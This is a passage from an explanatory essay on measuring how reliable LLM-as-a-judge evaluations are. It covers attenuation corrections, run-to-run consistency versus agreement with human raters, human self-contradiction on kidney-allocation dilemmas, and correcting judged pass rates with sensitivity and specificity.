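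The formula assumes that random errors in the two sets of scores are unrelated to each other and to the underlying values. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives the shortfall from this assumption and notes that more observations will not remove the shortfall. The assumption fails if, for example, the human raters saw the judge's scores first, because an accidentally high score from the judge could then raise theirs.

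Spearman (1910) defended the correction on the grounds that a correlation has little scientific value if it depends on how efficiently somebody measured the two things. For someone choosing a judge, though, the efficiency of measurement matters too. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, passes on the caution that the correction does not improve a measure's predictive power. The right correction depends on how people will use the judge:

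| Comparison | Correlation in the example |
|---|---|
| One judge score with one human rating | 0.45 |
| One judge score with the human average over many ratings | 0.45 / √0.49 = 0.64 |
| Judge's average over many runs with the human average | 0.45 / 0.63 = 0.71 |

Someone who will run the judge once should not claim the 0.71.

Noise in human ratings often explains only part of a low correlation. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compares automated estimates of how safe streets look with people's ratings of the same images, and finds a correlation of 0.262. Each image had about seven ratings, and a single rating had a reliability of 0.138, so even a perfect model could have reached a correlation of only about 0.74. Correcting for this limit raises the observed correlation to 0.355, which is still low.

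A "human ceiling" can also mean either how well a typical rater agrees with the group average or the highest agreement possible given the noise in the ratings. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) uses fluency ratings of 140 items by 80 people. One rater typically correlated 0.62 with the group average, but a perfect scorer could reach 0.99 because averaging 80 ratings removes nearly all the noise. A judge with a correlation of 0.70 would beat a typical rater and still be far from the best possible result.

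### Errors that repeat

A judge's score for item i in run r can be written as

score = t_i + b_i + e_ir

where t_i is the score the item deserves, b_i is an error the judge makes on that item every time, and e_ir is run-to-run noise. Subtracting one run from another removes both t_i and b_i. Repeated runs therefore contain no information about the persistent error, and averaging them leaves it intact. The reliability in Spearman's formula counts b_i as signal for the same reason.

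Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges at temperature zero and measured both repeatability and position bias for 16 of them. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability, at 0.992, but the share of wins it gave to one position was 19 points from an even split. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and was 12.5 points from an even split. On JudgeBench, a set of comparisons with objectively correct answers, Qwen matched the label 64.5% of the time. Its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.289, the third lowest of the 21.

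They also argue that raw agreement with people greatly overstates a judge's ability. On MT-Bench, the best judge had 84.9% raw agreement but a kappa of 0.511. They attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third, but that would give a kappa of 0.77:

(0.849 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.77

The raw agreement figure leaves out items that human raters called ties. If kappa includes those items, ties could account for much of the gap between the two figures. Correcting for chance is still sensible, but both figures need to cover the same items.

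*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two small open-weight judges with nine human annotators. The annotators scored 300 replies from an instruction-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each judge scored every reply three times.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
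| Average score compared with people's | 23.0 points higher | 9.5 points higher |
| Average standard deviation between runs | 0.277 | 0.395 |

"Consistency" here means that all three whole-number scores were identical. The standard deviations are compatible with the high consistency rates because they reflect rare, large changes rather than frequent small ones. The average of 0.277 includes a zero for every reply whose score did not change. Scores changed for only 8 of Llama's 300 replies, so the standard deviations for those 8 must average about 10 points. If one score in each set of three differed from the other two, it differed by about 22 points. For Qwen, scores changed for 23 replies, typically by about 11 points.

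The judges rarely changed their scores, and pairs of human annotators correlated at 0.967 on average, so noise cannot explain the low correlations between judges and people. The judges must have differed from people consistently. They also correlated more with each other (0.531) than with people, so they probably shared some of these differences.

Agreement with human raters varied by subject. Llama's correlation with them was 0.592 on factual questions but 0.026 on mathematics, where Qwen's was 0.506. Both judges are small and the replies came from a very weak model, so the correlations provide little evidence about current judges. The results still show that a judge can repeat its verdicts almost perfectly while agreeing poorly with people.

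### Whether self-consistency has to come first

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, by Choi, Park and colleagues, describes a two-phase procedure in which a judge must pass a consistency test before the evaluator compares it with human raters.

The first phase uses four versions of the judge's prompt: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Choi and colleagues then fit a model in which each item j has one underlying quality θ_j, shared by all four versions:

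P(score of at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p(θ_j − β_pk)))

For prompt version p, α_p is how sharply the scores separate good items from bad ones, and β_pk is the quality needed to reach score k. The judge passes if it meets two conditions:

- **Prompt consistency.** Items with the same score vary in estimated quality, and the amount of that variation should be similar for every version of the prompt. Its coefficient of variation must be below 0.10.
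- **Reliability.** More than 70% of the variance in estimated quality must reflect differences between items instead of estimation error.

In the second phase, the evaluator compares the judge's quality estimates with estimates from human scores. One measure compares how widely the two sets spread between the lowest and highest scores, and another gives the distance between their distributions.

The procedure does not test self-agreement in the usual sense, because the judges ran at temperature zero and no identical prompt was rerun. The prompt-consistency figure could also be low if all four versions were equally noisy, so the reliability figure is needed to detect that case. As Zhu showed for other coefficients, a reliability threshold partly reflects how varied the items are.

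Choi and colleagues do not follow their own order strictly. They report second-phase results for all seven judges, although none met the prompt-consistency condition on any image-quality criterion. They conclude that the judges assess something different from what people assess in images, which is reasonable because the judges' reliability on those criteria was high (0.80 to 0.96). A judge can therefore fail the first phase and still yield an informative comparison with people.

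A broader objection to requiring consistency first is that a noisy judge can be accurate on average. Suppose two judges make two-way choices on items with fixed human verdicts. The noisy judge gives the human verdict 70% of the time on every item, while the consistent judge always gives it on 70% of items and never on the rest.

| | Noisy judge | Stubborn judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people, one run | 70% | 70% |
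| Agreement with itself | 58% | 100% |
| Agreement with people, majority of 11 runs | 92% | 70% |

A rule that rejected inconsistent judges would reject the one that 11 runs could turn into the better judge.

Averaging over items can also increase agreement between judges and human raters. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and a panel of judges rated 300 samples of model behavior. Their ratings of guardedness correlated 0.60 on individual samples and 0.78 after averaging by model. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern for interpretations of interviews with teachers in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* The judge's scores followed the broad direction of human ratings across five models but often diverged on individual excerpts. Neither result proves that the item-level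 disagreement was run-to-run noise, since averaging also cancels persistent errors that point in different directions.

Single-run agreement is also a valid figure for single-run use. If a moderation system will run the judge once per post, and one run on a random sample of posts matches people 70% of the time, then 70% is the right estimate of how often the system will do so, because it already includes the run-to-run noise. Both judges in the table would agree with people at the same rate.

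A judge's high agreement with people sets a minimum for how often its runs agree with each other, even if no one has tested its consistency. If a judge matches fixed human labels 90% of the time, two independent runs must match each other at least 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

A single run does not show why the judge disagrees with the human raters. At 70% agreement, the judge could be noisy or could consistently reach different verdicts from the raters, so the evaluator cannot predict whether more runs would help. A mismatch on a particular item, such as the father's car keys, could reflect the judge's usual verdict or a chance result. The evaluator also cannot calculate the underlying correlation, because Spearman's formula requires the judge's reliability.

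Rerunning the judge before collecting human labels makes practical sense because the reruns don't need those labels. If the judge's verdicts on balanced items match from run to run no more often than chance, there is no reason to pay people to label those items. Otherwise, the evaluator can collect repeated runs and human labels in either order.

### How often people contradict themselves

People change their answers too, particularly on hard moral questions. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of two experiments, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six cases appeared twice in every session.

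People departed from their own usual answer at most 1% of the time on three cases where nearly everyone agreed, and 12% to 14% of the time on three controversial cases. These figures are minority shares, the same measure used for the judges. Allowing for differences between people, the rate on the controversial cases corresponds to roughly a one-in-five chance that a person's second answer contradicts their first.

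In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. The average minority share ranged from 6% to 20% across cases and was higher when the patients' advantages were harder to weigh against each other. These figures cover only about 29% of the people who started the study, and the others may have been less careful.

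Neither experiment gave the same cases to a language model, so the results can't be used to rank people against judges. Both experiments randomly swapped the patients' positions on the screen, so a fair test would do the same with the judge. The match still couldn't be exact, because a person may remember an earlier answer and repeat it, while a judge has no memory of earlier calls.

A change of answer can also have different causes in a person than in a judge. Keswani and colleagues distinguish arbitrary changes, such as those caused by tiredness, from legitimate ones, in which someone has thought further and now holds another view. They found that some participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients over time, while others changed without a clear pattern. If a judge's last verdict was never in its context, the judge cannot have reconsidered it between runs. Its verdicts may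 still change because of several competing standards rather than pure noise.

Feng and colleagues conclude from their human test that people are an unreliable gold standard. The human verdicts conflicted between the two answer orders on 14.5% of pairs in the easy set and 33.2% in the hard set. Seven of the 13 language-model judges had a lower conflict rate on the easy set, and three did on the hard set. But different people judged the two orders, so the fair comparison would be with conflicts between two different model judges rather than between one judge's own verdicts. The result supports caution about relying on one person's label, especially when the answers are close in quality.

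An evaluator can measure human self-agreement by giving each rater some items again after a few days, and even a small check can change how the results are interpreted. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), one person rated 20 pairs of programs and repeated four of them, giving the same rating only 25% of the time. The judge disagreed with this person on individual items about as much as the person disagreed with themselves, so the paper draws no conclusions from single items. It does report that the judge systematically separated the two kinds of program more than the human did, with an average gap 2.8 times as large. The rank correlation of 0.77 did not reveal this difference.

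### When people disagree with each other

Suppose 60 people in a group of 100 always say that hiding the father's keys is acceptable, and 40 always say it is not. Each person is perfectly consistent, but two people drawn at random agree only 52% of the time, and no single verdict can match more than 60% of the group. An evaluator who corrected for low agreement between raters would treat the 40 people's settled view as measurement error.

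Research on labeling hate speech gives reasons to expect this. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021) argues that annotators judge the same text in systematically different ways because they bring different mental frameworks to it. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) warns that taking the majority label on such tasks can bias the results.

Checking whether raters agree with themselves helps distinguish settled disagreement from careless labeling. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) points out that annotators can be expected to agree with themselves even on subjective tasks where they are not expected to agree with each other. If two people disagree but each gives the same answer a week later, more labels from them will not resolve the disagreement. The item may be hard or the instructions unclear if both keep changing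 their answers. A consistent answer can still be poorly founded, because people, like model judges, can have persistent biases.

When human raters have different priorities, the judge's agreement rate with them depends on whom the evaluator recruits. If a judge matches 80% of verdicts from people who put safety first and 40% from people who put honesty first, its overall agreement is 60% when the groups are the same size and 70% when the safety group is three times as large. Reporting the two rates separately helps readers avoid mistaking a change in the sample for a change in the judge.

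### Correcting judged scores with human labels

Human labels can also correct a judge's overall pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a method that medical researchers developed for imperfect diagnostic tests. The evaluator has people label a sample of items and estimates two rates. Sensitivity, q₁, is how often the judge passes replies that people pass, and specificity, q₀, is how often it fails replies that people fail. If the judge passes a share p of a larger set, the corrected share is

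(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose q₁ is 0.9, q₀ is 0.7 and the judge passes 60% of replies. The corrected share of acceptable replies is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 50%. The judge correctly passes 45% of all replies and wrongly passes 15%, which is more than the 5% it wrongly fails.

The correction remains valid when verdicts vary from run to run, because q₁ and q₀ already include that noise. The evaluator only needs to use the judge in the same way on both sets. Estimating the rates from five-run majorities and then applying them to single verdicts would give the wrong answer. Noise makes the estimate less precise, however, and if q₁ + q₀ = 1, the judge is no better than chance and the formula divides by zero.

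The correction can require more human labels than it saves. In the example, 100 labeled replies of each kind give a 95% interval of about ±9 percentage points, even if the judge assesses unlimited replies. Using 200 human labels without a judge would give about ±7. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must exceed about 85% on both before the corrected estimate can be more precise than the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on the easier AlpacaEval benchmark.

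The method assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the labeled sample and the larger set, although the share of acceptable replies may differ. Error rates measured on medical questions could therefore give a wrong correction for questions about family conflicts.

The correction also assumes that the human labels are correct. Lee and colleagues state that they assume raters either agree or have had their disagreements resolved by a fixed procedure. If that is false, the correction can make a good estimate worse. Suppose the usual human verdict is "acceptable" for 70% of replies, and the judge always matches the usual verdict. If each label comes from one person who departs from the usual verdict 20% of the time, the judge will appear to have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.63. The correction then changes the judge's accurate 70% to 62%, the same share that the noisy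 labels alone would give.

More labels per item would fix the problem in that example, but they wouldn't resolve a lasting disagreement about what is acceptable. Suppose the sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7 came from the labels of people who put honesty first, and the labels of people who put safety first give 0.8 and 0.9. With the judge's pass rate still at 60%, the corrected share is 50% by the honesty group's labels and 71% by the safety group's. Each figure estimates the share of replies that group would accept. Treating one of them as the true rate of acceptable replies requires deciding whose standard applies, which the formula doesn't determine.
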